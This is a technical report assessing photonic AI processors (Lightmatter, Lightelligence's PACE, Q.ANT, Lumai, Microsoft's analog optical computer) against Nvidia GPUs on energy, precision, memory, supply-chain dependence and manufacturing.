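A larger matrix needs fewer conversions per multiply-add. An N × N optical core performs N² multiply-adds per pass with about 2N conversions, or about 2/N conversions per multiply-add. That ratio is about 0.5 when N = 4 and 0.03 when N = 64.

This ratio matters because conversion uses much more energy than the light does. If each conversion uses 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), conversion adds 0.5 picojoules to each multiply-add when N = 4 and 0.03 when N = 64. Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per multiply-add at its peak 8-bit rate, including everything else on the board. The N = 4 core therefore has almost no energy advantage left, even before the laser is counted.

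Measurements on small chips fit this pattern. *LightIN* reports tests of a mesh of 40 programmable cells that could multiply by 4 × 4 unitary matrices, but by general matrices only up to 3 × 3. The mesh used 1.875 picojoules per multiply-add, more than twice the H100's figure, at a precision of about 6 bits. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted processor that has nine inputs and three outputs and was connected to standard AI software.

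The 2/N rule assumes that the weights are already in place. Loading them takes N² further conversions, one per weight, so it pays to put many vectors through before changing the weights. If B vectors share each load, then

conversions per multiply-add = 2/N + 1/B

With N = 64 and B = 1, that is slightly more than one conversion per multiplication, so the advantage of the large matrix is lost. With B = 1,000, it falls to about 0.03. A language model reads a long prompt in large batches, so optical hardware needs few conversions per multiplication for this step. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each user, so the batch is only as large as the number of users it serves together.

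Photonic chips have to reload weights because none comes close to holding a large model. Lightmatter's processor, described below, holds 65,536 weights at once, so a model with 70 billion weights would need more than a million loads for each pass through the model. Even a 2,048 × 2,048 optical matrix, the largest described below, would need almost 17,000. Many chips set their interferometers with small heaters, which take microseconds to settle. In that time, a core that handles a billion vectors per second could process thousands of them. Thin-film lithium niobate is much faster because it responds to an electric field instead of heat. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports 60 billion weight updates per second, but on a device with only two modulators.

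### Noise and the cost of precision

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a detector in any short interval varies at random. If the average is n, the typical variation is √n, so the signal is √n times the noise. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels to tell apart, which requires twice the signal-to-noise ratio and therefore four times as many photons. A result with b bits of precision takes roughly 4ᵇ photons, or 256 for 4 bits and 65,536 for 8 bits.

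At the wavelengths used in telecoms, 65,536 photons carry only about 8 femtojoules (0.008 picojoules), and all N products in the sum share them. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) showed that with a long enough vector, the detector still collects plenty of photons even if each product contributes less than one on average. *Optical Transformers* (2023) adds that doubling the length of the sum ideally halves the number of photons each element needs, although the saving depends on the model's weights.

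*Optical Transformers* finds that the electronics for loading and detecting data usually use more energy than the optical arithmetic. In the photonic design for image recognition in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), the converters that read out the results use most of the energy, even though light does most of the computing. These converters also need more power as precision rises. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* says that the energy use of photonic computing grows exponentially with precision, and sometimes faster.

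*On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (2026) models whole photonic cores that raise throughput by sending many signals through the same hardware. Nvidia's H100 and B200 perform 2.8 and 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The modelled lithium niobate core reaches 3.9 trillion, but only at 2 bits of effective precision, and the silicon version reaches 2.5 trillion. IBM's NorthPole, an electronic research chip, reaches about 12 trillion at 2 bits, by the same paper's figures. The comparison somewhat favours the photonic cores, because the model leaves out memory, cooling and the link to the host computer.

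Designers can get more precision out of a low-precision core by splitting up the numbers. Some of the accelerators modelled in *Green Light* (2026) handle 8-bit numbers as 4-bit slices. If both factors are split in two, one multiplication becomes four. AI models have also come to need less precision, and many now run on 4-bit numbers. Lightmatter sees that trend as photonics' main opportunity, but GPUs benefit too, because they run much faster at 4 bits than at 16.

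### Space, and the operations light does badly

Q.ANT's comparison of one optical element with 1,200 transistors does not account for how small transistors are. An H100 has about 100 million of them per square millimetre, so 1,200 take up about 12 square micrometres. In Lightmatter's processor, a core with 128 × 128 weights measures 14 by 24.96 mm, according to Dumé, or about 21,000 square micrometres per weight. That is well over a thousand times the area of the 1,200 transistors, although the core's area includes the control circuits.

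Dumé also reports that Lightmatter's researchers think the architecture could grow to 512 × 512 on a single chip. At the present density, such a core would cover about 5,600 square millimetres, more than six times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so it would need much denser components. Sending several colours of light through the same components would also help, since each colour can carry its own vector.

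A neural network also needs operations other than matrix multiplication. After most multiplications it applies an activation function, such as one that sets all negative numbers to zero. Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Light beams normally pass through one another without affecting each other, so an ordinary optical chip can add and scale signals but cannot compute such functions. *Green Light* treats returning to digital electronics for these steps as unavoidable.

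Attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to each other, causes a further difficulty because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text. The chip cannot load either matrix once and reuse it for every user, as it could with fixed weights.

Q.ANT disagrees that light is bad at nonlinear functions. It argues that lithium niobate produces some of them naturally, and that models designed around them need fewer weights. In its example, a network learned to reproduce an image with about 250 million operations, compared with 670 million for a conventional network. This could be an advantage for new kinds of model, but it helps existing ones less. Q.ANT's software library lists the cosine as a native operation, but has to build softmax and the usual activation functions from simpler steps.

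### The two *Nature* papers of April 2025

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors, Lightmatter's (Ahmed et al.) and Lightelligence's PACE (Hua et al.), both much larger than earlier laboratory devices.

Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package and stacks four 128 × 128 photonic cores with electronic control chips. It contains 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

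The company got useful precision out of analog hardware in two ways. Its number format gives each block of numbers one shared scale, set by the largest number in the block, so a block of very small weights can use the core's full range instead of being lost in the noise. The processor also amplifies the analog result before converting it to digital, so that the converter can detect small differences, and the software later divides by the same factor. Too much amplification pushes the largest values beyond the converter's range, so the engineers have to balance detecting small differences against losing large values.

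The processor ran the image recognition model ResNet, the early language model BERT, and a DeepMind model that plays Atari games. Lightmatter says that the processor's accuracy approached that of 32-bit electronics without retraining. This holds best for images. ResNet kept 97.8% of its usual accuracy on a standard set of small pictures, as Liu and colleagues report. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* gives lower figures, with about 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification but just under 30% on questions in natural language. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption*, José Capmany, a professor of optical communications in Valencia, also judged the results not yet fully competitive on transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

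Outsiders have disagreed about the processor's speed. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, calculated that it was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and about equal to the A100's successor, the H100, according to heise online. He also said that the paper disclosed too little for a final judgement. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the peak figures, since the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 30 times Lightmatter's 65.5 trillion. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting. GPU makers count each multiply-add as two operations, but Lightmatter may have counted it as one, since four cores of 128 × 128 weights perform 65.5 trillion multiply-adds per second if they complete a pass every nanosecond. Even if Lightmatter's figure should be doubled, the H100 would be 15 times as fast.

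PACE is a 64 × 64 optical matrix with more than 16,000 photonic components, joined to a 28 nm electronic chip. Its average precision is 7.61 bits, and a cycle takes 3 nanoseconds. Its input is a vector of zeros and ones, which is simpler than the inputs of an AI model. PACE multiplies the vector by the matrix, compares each result with a threshold to get a new vector of zeros and ones, and repeats this with the new vector until the values settle.

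This procedure suits optimisation problems such as max-cut, where the aim is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The engineers add extra noise on purpose because random errors can push the search out of a poor solution, but most AI models don't benefit from noise in this way.

Dumé reports that PACE solved a problem of this kind in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU system. The five nanoseconds are probably the delay of a single step, since each cycle takes 3 nanoseconds and a solution can take thousands of cycles. In the demonstration that Lightelligence describes for an earlier version of PACE, the processor runs 5,000 cycles, which would take at least 15 microseconds at that speed. Liu and colleagues, who all work for Lightelligence, put the advantage in computing time at two orders of magnitude. They give the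 power consumption of Lightmatter's processor but not of PACE.

Dumé's statement that both chips matched electronic ones in raw performance is true only in a narrow sense. PACE had a much shorter delay on one type of problem, and Lightmatter's processor came close to normal accuracy on some models, but neither did nearly as much AI work per second as a GPU. Lightelligence has since released *PACE 2*, a card with a 128 × 128 matrix and 8-bit output. Lightmatter presents its processor as research for the future and says it is now "fully committed" to connecting chips.

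### Q.ANT's demonstrations

Q.ANT has gone further than Lightmatter in selling photonic computing to data centres. In June 2026 it showed two new workloads at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg. One was a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The other was TiRex, a recurrent neural network from the Austrian company NXAI that forecasts the next values in a series, such as prices or weather readings.

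The diffusion model has only 59 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it was a useful test of accumulated error. A diffusion model repeatedly feeds its output back into itself, so small analog errors could build up until they ruined the picture. That did not happen, and Q.ANT concludes that error propagation does not limit photonic AI computing. The result supports that conclusion for a model of this size, but a large language model has far more layers and weights for errors to pass through.

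In November 2026 the company presented a new version of its processor, the NPU Gen 2+, in Chicago. It can perform a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, in a single pass of light. Q.ANT paired it with an AMD GPU to run a language model in which the optical transform replaced an attention layer. The announcement, published in Photonics Online as *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, does not give the model's size, speed, energy use or the quality of its answers.

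The missing quality figure matters most, because the demonstration changed the model by replacing attention with a Fourier transform. Attention computes a new pattern for mixing the words of each text, while a Fourier transform uses the same pattern for every text, so the change may have made the model worse. It is also unclear how much of the work the GPU did.

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre already run Q.ANT's processors alongside conventional hardware, and the German cloud company IONOS placed the first commercial orders in May 2026. Q.ANT describes the centres' use as production work but also offers the server "for evaluation in select data center environments". It plans to sell commercial systems that combine Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027.

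Tests at the Leibniz centre measured Q.ANT's second-generation processor against its first. The newer processor had 50 times the throughput on matrix multiplication, was 25 times as fast on ResNet-18 and used one-sixth of the energy on typical workloads. These figures do not show how it compares with a GPU.

Q.ANT's best-known claim is a 30-fold energy saving, which Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* describes as a target "at the photonic circuit level". Q.ANT bases it on 76 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation in lithium niobate, compared with 2,300 in ordinary electronics. The complete processor card draws 150 watts and performs 8 billion operations per second. That is about 19 million femtojoules per operation, or about 250,000 times the optical figure, so almost all of the card's power goes to something other than the optical arithmetic. The 2,300-femtojoule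 figure for electronics is also high, since an H100 at full speed needs about 700 femtojoules for a whole multiply-add.

### Lumai's language models

The British company Lumai has run much larger models. It sends light through three-dimensional space instead of along channels on a chip, which leaves room for a matrix of up to 2,048 × 2,048, according to Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era*. At that size, each multiply-add requires about 0.001 conversions (2/N). Lumai states a precision equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers.

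Lumai announced in *A first for optical compute* (April 2026) that its Iris Nova server runs Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in real time. An optical engine does the heavy matrix multiplication, and a digital processor handles control and software. Lumai recommends the server for reading prompts and not for writing answers, which fits the batch-size rule above.

Iris Nova is the strongest evidence so far that light can take part in running a large language model. But the announcement doesn't give tokens per second, measured power, accuracy, or how the work is divided between the optical engine and the digital processor. The figure of 100 trillion operations per joule on Lumai's website, more than 20 times the B200's, is for the servers planned to follow Iris Nova.

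Research on larger models gives some reason to expect such gains eventually. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the modelling in *Optical Transformers* as showing that optics saves energy mainly with large models and large batches, where the fixed energy used for conversion is spread over more multiplications. This forecast has a sound arithmetical basis, but it assumes optical hardware much larger than a 128 × 128 core.

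### Throughput compared with a current GPU

The table compares three generations of Nvidia GPU with the two photonic processors for which both speed and power figures have been published. All the speeds are peak rates, which real workloads seldom reach. The power figure for Rubin, the current generation, comes from Nvidia's specification of 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, so it includes each GPU's share of the power used by everything else in the building.

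| Processor | Number format | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT NPU Gen 2 | 16-bit | 0.008 | 150 | 0.00005 |
| Lightmatter (2025) | 16-bit, shared scale | 65.5 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 2,500 | 7 |

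At 16 bits, one Rubin GPU does the work of about 60 Lightmatter processors or 500,000 Q.ANT cards. Together, the cards would draw 75 megawatts. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token, which would take one Q.ANT card more than 17 seconds at its peak rate.

Q.ANT expects to catch up quickly. Its roadmap goes from 100 million operations per second in 2024 to a target of 100 trillion in 2028, a millionfold increase in four years. Its second-generation processor was already 80 times faster than the first. But even if Q.ANT meets the target, its 2028 processor will perform only one-fortieth as many operations per second as Rubin does now. Q.ANT also hopes to need fewer operations, but that would not close the gap, because its own example saved less than two-thirds of them.

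### What would show that light can displace GPUs

No company has published evidence that a photonic processor has trained a large model or served one to the public at scale. Lumai and Q.ANT are still offering their servers for evaluation. Lumai has some public backing. It reports that the British research agency ARIA is deploying Lumai's technology in a laboratory and that the UK's AI Research Resource has chosen the company as a supplier.

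Optical training is at an even earlier stage. The two-modulator lithium niobate device learned to classify and group images of 112 × 112 pixels. Training a large model is harder than running one, because the weights change after every step and many of the changes are too small for a low-precision device to register.

A convincing result would be a photonic system that ran a current large model at its normal accuracy and, including its lasers, converters, memory and any supporting GPU, cost less and used less energy per token than a current GPU. Lightmatter itself notes that moving data uses at least as much energy as computing, so much of the energy use would remain even if multiplication used none.

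MLPerf, an existing industry benchmark, is a suitable test because it sets minimum accuracy levels and publishes results from competing suppliers. Nvidia reports almost 1.1 million tokens per second on MLPerf's test of serving GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. A photonic system would need to produce more tokens per joule and per dollar than competing systems, and buyers would then have to order it in quantity. It would not need to match Nvidia's total, which depends on how many processors the supplier connects.

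The view that photonic hardware will make chip production less concentrated also requires its electronics to come from older factories. The evidence on this point is more favourable, since Lightmatter's control chips use a 12 nm process and PACE's use a 28 nm process, neither of which needs EUV. So far, though, these processors don't perform well enough to make GPU buyers want them.

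## What a photonic processor still needs from today's suppliers

Even a photonic processor good enough to replace GPUs would contain a great deal of electronics. Where those electronics came from would determine how much the processor reduced reliance on TSMC and the memory makers. Lightmatter's 2025 processor is a useful example because several groups have described its hardware. The company's account, *A New Kind of Computer*, names the host processors but no foundry, laser maker or memory supplier, so some of the makers below are inferred from Lightmatter's other products.

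### Lightmatter's processor, part by part

Lightmatter's 2025 processor package holds four photonic cores and two 12 nm control chips. The company owns no factory. For the M1000, an optical link product, it buys silicon from GlobalFoundries and packaging from Amkor and ASE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lightmatter unveils high-performance photonic 'superchip', claims world's fastest AI interconnect*. GlobalFoundries also supplied the photonic process for Lightmatter's 2020 test chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lightmatter's Mars SoC Bends Light to Process Data*. GlobalFoundries therefore probably made the 2025 cores, and it may well have made the control chips too, since it sells a 12 nm process.

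Moyer's *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* describes a GlobalFoundries process that puts optical and electronic circuits on a single 45 nm chip. A similar process would be consistent with Dumé's report that each of Lightmatter's cores includes its own analog and mixed-signal circuits as well as its optics. Those circuits probably include the converters, which designers build into a chip instead of buying separately.

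Transistors may even do the multiplying. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* describes the processor as broadcasting its inputs with light, then weighting and adding them electronically. The 2025 review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* instead describes the cores as networks of interferometers. If the first description is right, light mainly carries the numbers across the core, and the electronics do part of the arithmetic.

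Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light. According to the case study, a circuit made entirely of indium phosphide can produce up to 250 milliwatts per laser, so the processor would need at least seven such lasers. Lasers bonded onto silicon reach only about 40 milliwatts each, so it would need about 40 of them.

| Part | What is documented | What is inferred | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
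| Photonic cores | Four chips, made with standard chip processes | GlobalFoundries, at a mature node | Other photonic foundries, after a redesign |
| Control chips | Two chips, 12 nm | GlobalFoundries | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC at 14 nm |
| Converters | Each core has its own mixed-signal circuits | Converters are among them | Whoever makes the cores |
| On-chip memory | The 2020 test chip had 30 megabytes | Static memory in the control chips | Whoever makes the control chips |
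| Main memory | "Conventional" memory system | Ordinary DRAM on the card or in the host | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, CXMT; only the first three for HBM |
| Laser | 1.6 watts of light in total | Indium phosphide | A few laser makers |
| Package | Six chips, with cores stacked on control chips | Amkor or ASE | TSMC, Intel |
| Host computer | Two Intel Xeons for up to eight photonic processors | None | AMD, makers of Arm-based processors |

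Nothing in the table has to come from TSMC, and nothing needs EUV lithography or high-bandwidth memory, which supports the spreading view. But "who else could supply it" means who could do so after months or years of work, because engineers fit a chip design to one foundry's process and must redo much of it for another. The table is also short partly because the processor ran small models, which need little memory.

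### Whether old electronics suffice

Old electronics are enough to build a photonic processor, as Lightmatter did at 12 nm and Lightelligence at 28 nm. It is less clear that they are enough to compete with a GPU, and the transistor count suggests they may not be.

Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 15 times as many. Per unit of speed, the photonic processor uses about nine times as many transistors as the GPU, or about five times as many if Lightmatter counted each multiply-add as one operation. In this device, light has added to the transistors' work instead of reducing it as intended, partly because each of the roughly one million photonic components needs dedicated circuits to control and stabilise it. A commercial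 version might need far fewer transistors, but Shen's argument for 28 nm electronics assumes that light has already taken over most of their work.

What a designer loses by moving the remaining electronics to an older node depends on the type of circuit.

Digital logic loses the most from a move to an older process. TSMC advertised that its 16 nm process used about 70% less power than its 28 nm process at the same speed, or ran about 65% faster. Its 12 nm process is a refinement of the 16 nm one, so going back from 12 nm to 28 nm would roughly triple the energy that the control logic uses. Going back from 5 nm would increase it even more.

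On-chip memory mainly takes up more space when made on an older process. TSMC's densest memory cell covers about 0.127 square micrometres at 28 nm, 0.074 at 16 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. Lightmatter's 2020 test chip had 30 megabytes of memory, or about 250 million cells. The cells alone would cover 32 square millimetres at 28 nm, 19 at 16 nm and 5 at 5 nm. The whole control chip measured 50 square millimetres, so memory would have filled most of it at 28 nm. The designer would have to make the chip bigger or store less on it. Storing less means fetching data from outside the chip more often, which takes more time and energy than reading it on the chip.

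Converters are partly analog, and analog circuits gain less from shrinking than digital ones. A converter that must tell 256 levels apart needs capacitors large enough to keep random thermal noise below one level at any process node. But its switches and digital logic get faster and more efficient at smaller nodes.

A rough calculation shows when the converters' node matters. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* gives the energy of a converter per conversion step, and an 8-bit conversion counts as 2⁸ = 256 steps. For each channel of an optical core,

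power = digital-to-analog converter + amplifier + analog-to-digital converter

At a billion samples per second, each of the channel's two converters uses 15 femtojoules per step, or about 4 milliwatts. The amplifier that boosts the detector's current uses about 30 milliwatts, so the channel uses about 38 milliwatts in total. If we assume that an older node would double the energy of both converters and leave the amplifier unchanged, the total would rise by only 20%. At ten billion samples per second, the converters together use about 169 milliwatts and the amplifier still uses about 30, so the same doubling would raise the total by 85%.

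Converters made on old nodes therefore work fairly well in slow photonic processors but not in fast ones, and speed is one of the main reasons to use light. Designers can reach high speeds on an old node by having several slow converters take turns, but the extra converters take up space and use power.

*Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that conversion circuits already take up more than half of the chip in Lightening-Transformer, a photonic accelerator design for language models. To save space, each 32 × 32 optical array has only one analog-to-digital converter. But the array produces 1,024 results at a time, so the optics sit idle while the converter processes them. Increasing a converter's precision from 4 to 5 bits also doubles its size in the same technology.

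Fast 28 nm electronics do exist. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) cites a 28 nm optical receiver that handles 100 gigabits per second, but it is built for data links and has to distinguish only four levels of brightness. The roadmap also cites a 5 nm electronic AI accelerator that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, almost 70 times the 1.4 trillion per joule of the best 4-bit design in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*. The electronic figure is a research chip's peak, not what a data centre would get, but the chip could fall far short of it and still be ahead. Because electronic rivals can also use the newest nodes, photonic designers have to beat those chips rather than the 28 nm chips of a decade ago.

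Photonic processor designers who use GlobalFoundries will have to change suppliers if they decide they also need newer electronics, because GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. For 5 nm control chips, they would have to go to TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and their processors would then depend on some of the same factories as GPUs.

### Memory is the harder dependency

An optical core can multiply by a model's weights but cannot store a large model. Lightmatter describes a scalable memory comparable to DRAM as an unresolved challenge "without clear practical solutions". *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* also names the link between memory and the accelerator as a bottleneck.

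To generate one token, a processor running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes. Lightmatter's processor sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot. A current slot of this type carries about 64 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights from the host's memory would take more than a second per token, no matter how fast the optical computation was. The H100's high-bandwidth memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the same read takes about 0.02 seconds. Serving many users together spreads each read over more tokens, but the GPU can do that too.

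A photonic processor that generates answers at a competitive speed would therefore probably need HBM beside it. It would then depend on SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory, and on the dense packaging that joins that memory to a processor. It could still avoid the leading-edge foundry, but not EUV, because SK hynix and Samsung use EUV machines for some layers of the memory chips in current HBM.

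Slower, cheaper memory may be enough for reading prompts, because each load of weights serves thousands of tokens. Electronic processors can make the same saving. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, an electronic processor for reading prompts announced in 2025, uses graphics memory in place of HBM. The same three companies make both kinds of memory, so the switch relieves the HBM shortage more than it reduces dependence on those companies. Using ordinary DRAM would make CXMT a possible supplier.

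### Designs built from common parts

Some engineers try to avoid these needs by not building the processor on a flat chip. Microsoft researchers in Cambridge built a computer that sends light through open space between parts from consumer electronics. *Analog optical computing for sustainable AI and beyond* (Parmigiani and Chu, 2024) explains the choice of parts: a row of tiny LEDs of the kind display makers are developing supplies the inputs, a chip from a digital projector holds the weights, and a sensor like the one in a smartphone camera adds up the light. Factories already make all three in volume.

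*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine. Sixteen gallium nitride LEDs shine on a liquid-crystal panel, which dims the light according to the weights. Sixteen silicon detectors collect the light, and amplifiers from Analog Devices and Texas Instruments process the resulting currents and feed them back to the LEDs. One trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The signal stays analog until it settles, so the machine needs a digital reading only at the end and avoids most of the conversions that other photonic processors need. It also keeps its weights in the panel instead of fetching them from memory. It has no indium phosphide laser, no HBM and no advanced processor in the loop.

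The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it works through them in batches. Digital computers still do the rest of the work. Microsoft's researchers trained the models digitally, and in their handwriting test an ordinary computer also had to shrink each image to 16 numbers and turn the machine's output into an answer. Those two steps used 12,704 weights, about 50 times as many as the optical part. A larger optical machine could take over more of the work, but only for models that repeatedly feed their output back into themselves until it settles, which today's standard language models don't do.

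The projections also assume better parts than the prototype has. Kalinin and colleagues estimate 500 trillion operations per joule for a machine with 100 million weights, which would perform 400,000 trillion operations per second at 800 watts. That speed assumes two operations per weight, two billion times a second. The prototype's LEDs operate at a tenth of that rate, 200 million times a second. The designers would also need to shrink each optical module to about 4 centimetres and replace the amplifiers with custom analog chips, so the finished machine would contain fewer off-the-shelf parts than the prototype.

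Keeping all the weights in place becomes expensive as models grow. A projector panel has about 4 million pixels, so a 70-billion-weight model would need at least 17,500 modules. The same model fits in the memory of a single H100 at one byte per weight. Kalinin and colleagues aim for 0.1 to 2 billion weights, with 50 to 1,000 modules. Reusing a smaller set of modules would require rewriting the panels, and liquid crystals usually take milliseconds to respond, during which light could go around the loop tens of thousands of times.

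*All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* describes another way to avoid converters. Light from a scene passes through an optical element that picks out features, and the resulting currents go straight into an analog electronic chip. The device performs 74,800 trillion operations per joule, but on simple tasks such as sorting images into three classes, which it does with 82% accuracy. Removing the converters works best when the input is already light and the output is only a label.

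Lumai, whose server runs the largest models of any optical system so far, instead kept the digital electronics. Its beams also travel through open space, but Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* lists high-speed data conversion and three tiers of memory as parts of the system. The memory holds the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model saves for every token it has read. If the fastest tier is HBM, Lumai depends on the same three companies as Nvidia. A customer who used the server only to process prompts, as Lumai suggests, would buy fewer GPUs for prompts but would still need them, or something like them, to generate the answers.

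### How far demand for advanced chips could fall

A simple model shows what partial substitution would do to demand. Let f be the share of AI computing that moves to light. Let s be the amount of leading-edge silicon that each unit of moved work still needs, compared with what it needed before. If total computing stays constant, demand for leading-edge silicon becomes

D = (1 − f) + f × s

If 60% of the work moves to photonic processors and still needs a fifth as much leading-edge silicon as before, demand for that silicon falls by almost half, to D = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of its original level. If total computing then doubles, demand rises to 1.04, slightly above where it started. Growth by a factor of 1 ÷ D, or 1.92 in this example, cancels the saving. If computing doubled every year, that would take about 11 months.

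All the values in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result moves.

| Case | f | s | Demand, same total computing | Demand, computing doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge silicon, main example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Leading-edge silicon, all remaining electronics from older nodes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Leading-edge silicon, light replaces only the multipliers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
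| HBM, same need as before | 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| HBM, slightly lower need | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

The value of s is more doubtful than the value of f. Much of a GPU's area holds circuits for memory, control and communication rather than multipliers. If light does the multiplying and an advanced chip still does the rest, s could easily be 0.7. The case with s = 0 describes Lightmatter's current processor, which uses 12 nm control chips, but processors like it are probably too slow for 60% of AI computing to move to them soon.

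For memory, s stays near 1 as long as optical cores can't store the models. It could exceed 1 if a photonic processor had so little on-chip memory that it had to fetch the same weights several times. It could drop well below 1 if most of the work moved to photonic processors was prompt reading that used cheaper memory. In the main example, demand would double for HBM makers and stay almost the same for TSMC, so photonic processors could make memory the tighter of the two bottlenecks.

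Lower demand alone would also not make the market for advanced chips less concentrated. If TSMC and Samsung each lost 48% of their orders, TSMC would still have about 90% of what remained, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would stay at about 8,200. Buyers would gain some bargaining power because TSMC would have idle capacity. The market for AI processors of all kinds would become less concentrated only if companies other than today's leaders made the photonic ones.

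## Who can manufacture photonic chips

Many factories have lithography machines that could print a photonic chip, but only a handful of companies make silicon photonic chips in volume for data centres. The others mostly lack a process that makes smooth waveguides, a library of tested components, optical test equipment and a way to attach fibres accurately.

### From wafer to finished chip

A silicon photonic chip usually starts as a silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafer. Its top layer of silicon is often 220 nm thick and rests on two or three micrometres of glass, with ordinary silicon underneath for strength. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, compared with 1.44 for glass, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the silicon, as in an optical fibre. If the glass were too thin, light would leak through it into the silicon below.

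The foundry etches the top layer into strips roughly 450 nm wide, the waveguides that carry the light. It adds traces of other elements beside some of the waveguides to form modulators. Applying a voltage to a modulator changes the amount of electric charge in the silicon, which very slightly changes the speed of the light. Detectors need germanium, because silicon is transparent at the wavelengths that data links use. The foundry then covers everything in more glass and adds metal wiring. Someone still has to test the chip, supply it with laser light and attach the fibres.

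Most of these steps use ordinary chipmaking equipment. TrendForce's *Mass Production and Capacity Expansion Accelerate, Reshaping the Foundry Landscape* gives this as a major reason for the foundries' interest. A company with a modern factory for 300 mm silicon wafers can reuse its machines and expertise, which costs much less than building a new plant for materials such as indium phosphide.

### Why the right tools are not enough

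Light scatters wherever the side walls of a waveguide are rough. Engineers state the loss in decibels (dB):

share of light left = 10^(−loss in dB ÷ 10)

Silicon waveguides commonly lose about 2 dB per centimetre. After 3 cm the loss is 6 dB, which leaves only a quarter of the light. At 1 dB per centimetre, half would be left after the same distance. Loss from scattering grows with the square of the height of the bumps on the waveguide's surface, so a factory that halves their height cuts this loss to a quarter. The bumps are only a few nanometres high, so the etching has to be far more precise than the width of the waveguide would suggest.

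Waveguide width also matters, especially for ring modulators. A ring responds to light whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around it. If the waveguide is 1 nm too wide, the ring's wavelength shifts by roughly 1 nm, and neighbouring channels in a data link may be less than 2 nm apart. A small heater can correct the error but uses extra power. Photonic chips therefore need tight tolerances even though their features are coarse, so the oldest factories are poorly suited to making the best products. CanSemi, a Chinese foundry, has built a 300 mm photonics line for nodes from 90 to 65 nm and plans to move towards 45 nm.

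A new producer also needs a process design kit, a library of components that the foundry has already made and measured, with rules for combining them. Without one, a designer can't predict how much light a splitter will lose or how fast a modulator will respond. The foundry has to run many test wafers to collect these measurements. The kit also ties customers to the foundry, because another foundry's layers have different thicknesses and optical properties. LEDinside's *OpenLight and Tower Semiconductor Expand PH18DA Photonics Ecosystem* describes a kit from the design company OpenLight for a Tower process that builds lasers into the chip.

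Photonic chips take longer to test than electronic ones. An electronic tester touches a chip's metal contacts with needles, but a photonic tester also has to send light in and collect it, which means aligning a fibre with one device after another. Some chips have gratings that direct light upwards, so the foundry can test them before cutting the wafer. Chips that pass light through their edges are harder to test at that stage. TrendForce reports that test equipment and standards for co-packaged optics are still under development.

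Then comes the fibre. It carries light in a spot about 10 micrometres across, more than twenty times the width of the waveguide, so the chip needs a structure that changes the size of the beam. The two spots also have to line up. For spots of equal size,

share of light coupled = e^(−d² ÷ w²)

where d is the sideways error and w is the radius of the spot. With a radius of 5 micrometres, an error of 1 micrometre wastes 4% of the light. The spot from a laser has a radius nearer 1.5 micrometres, and there the same error wastes 36%. To keep the loss near 10%, the assembler has to place the parts within half a micrometre and hold them there as they heat up and expand.

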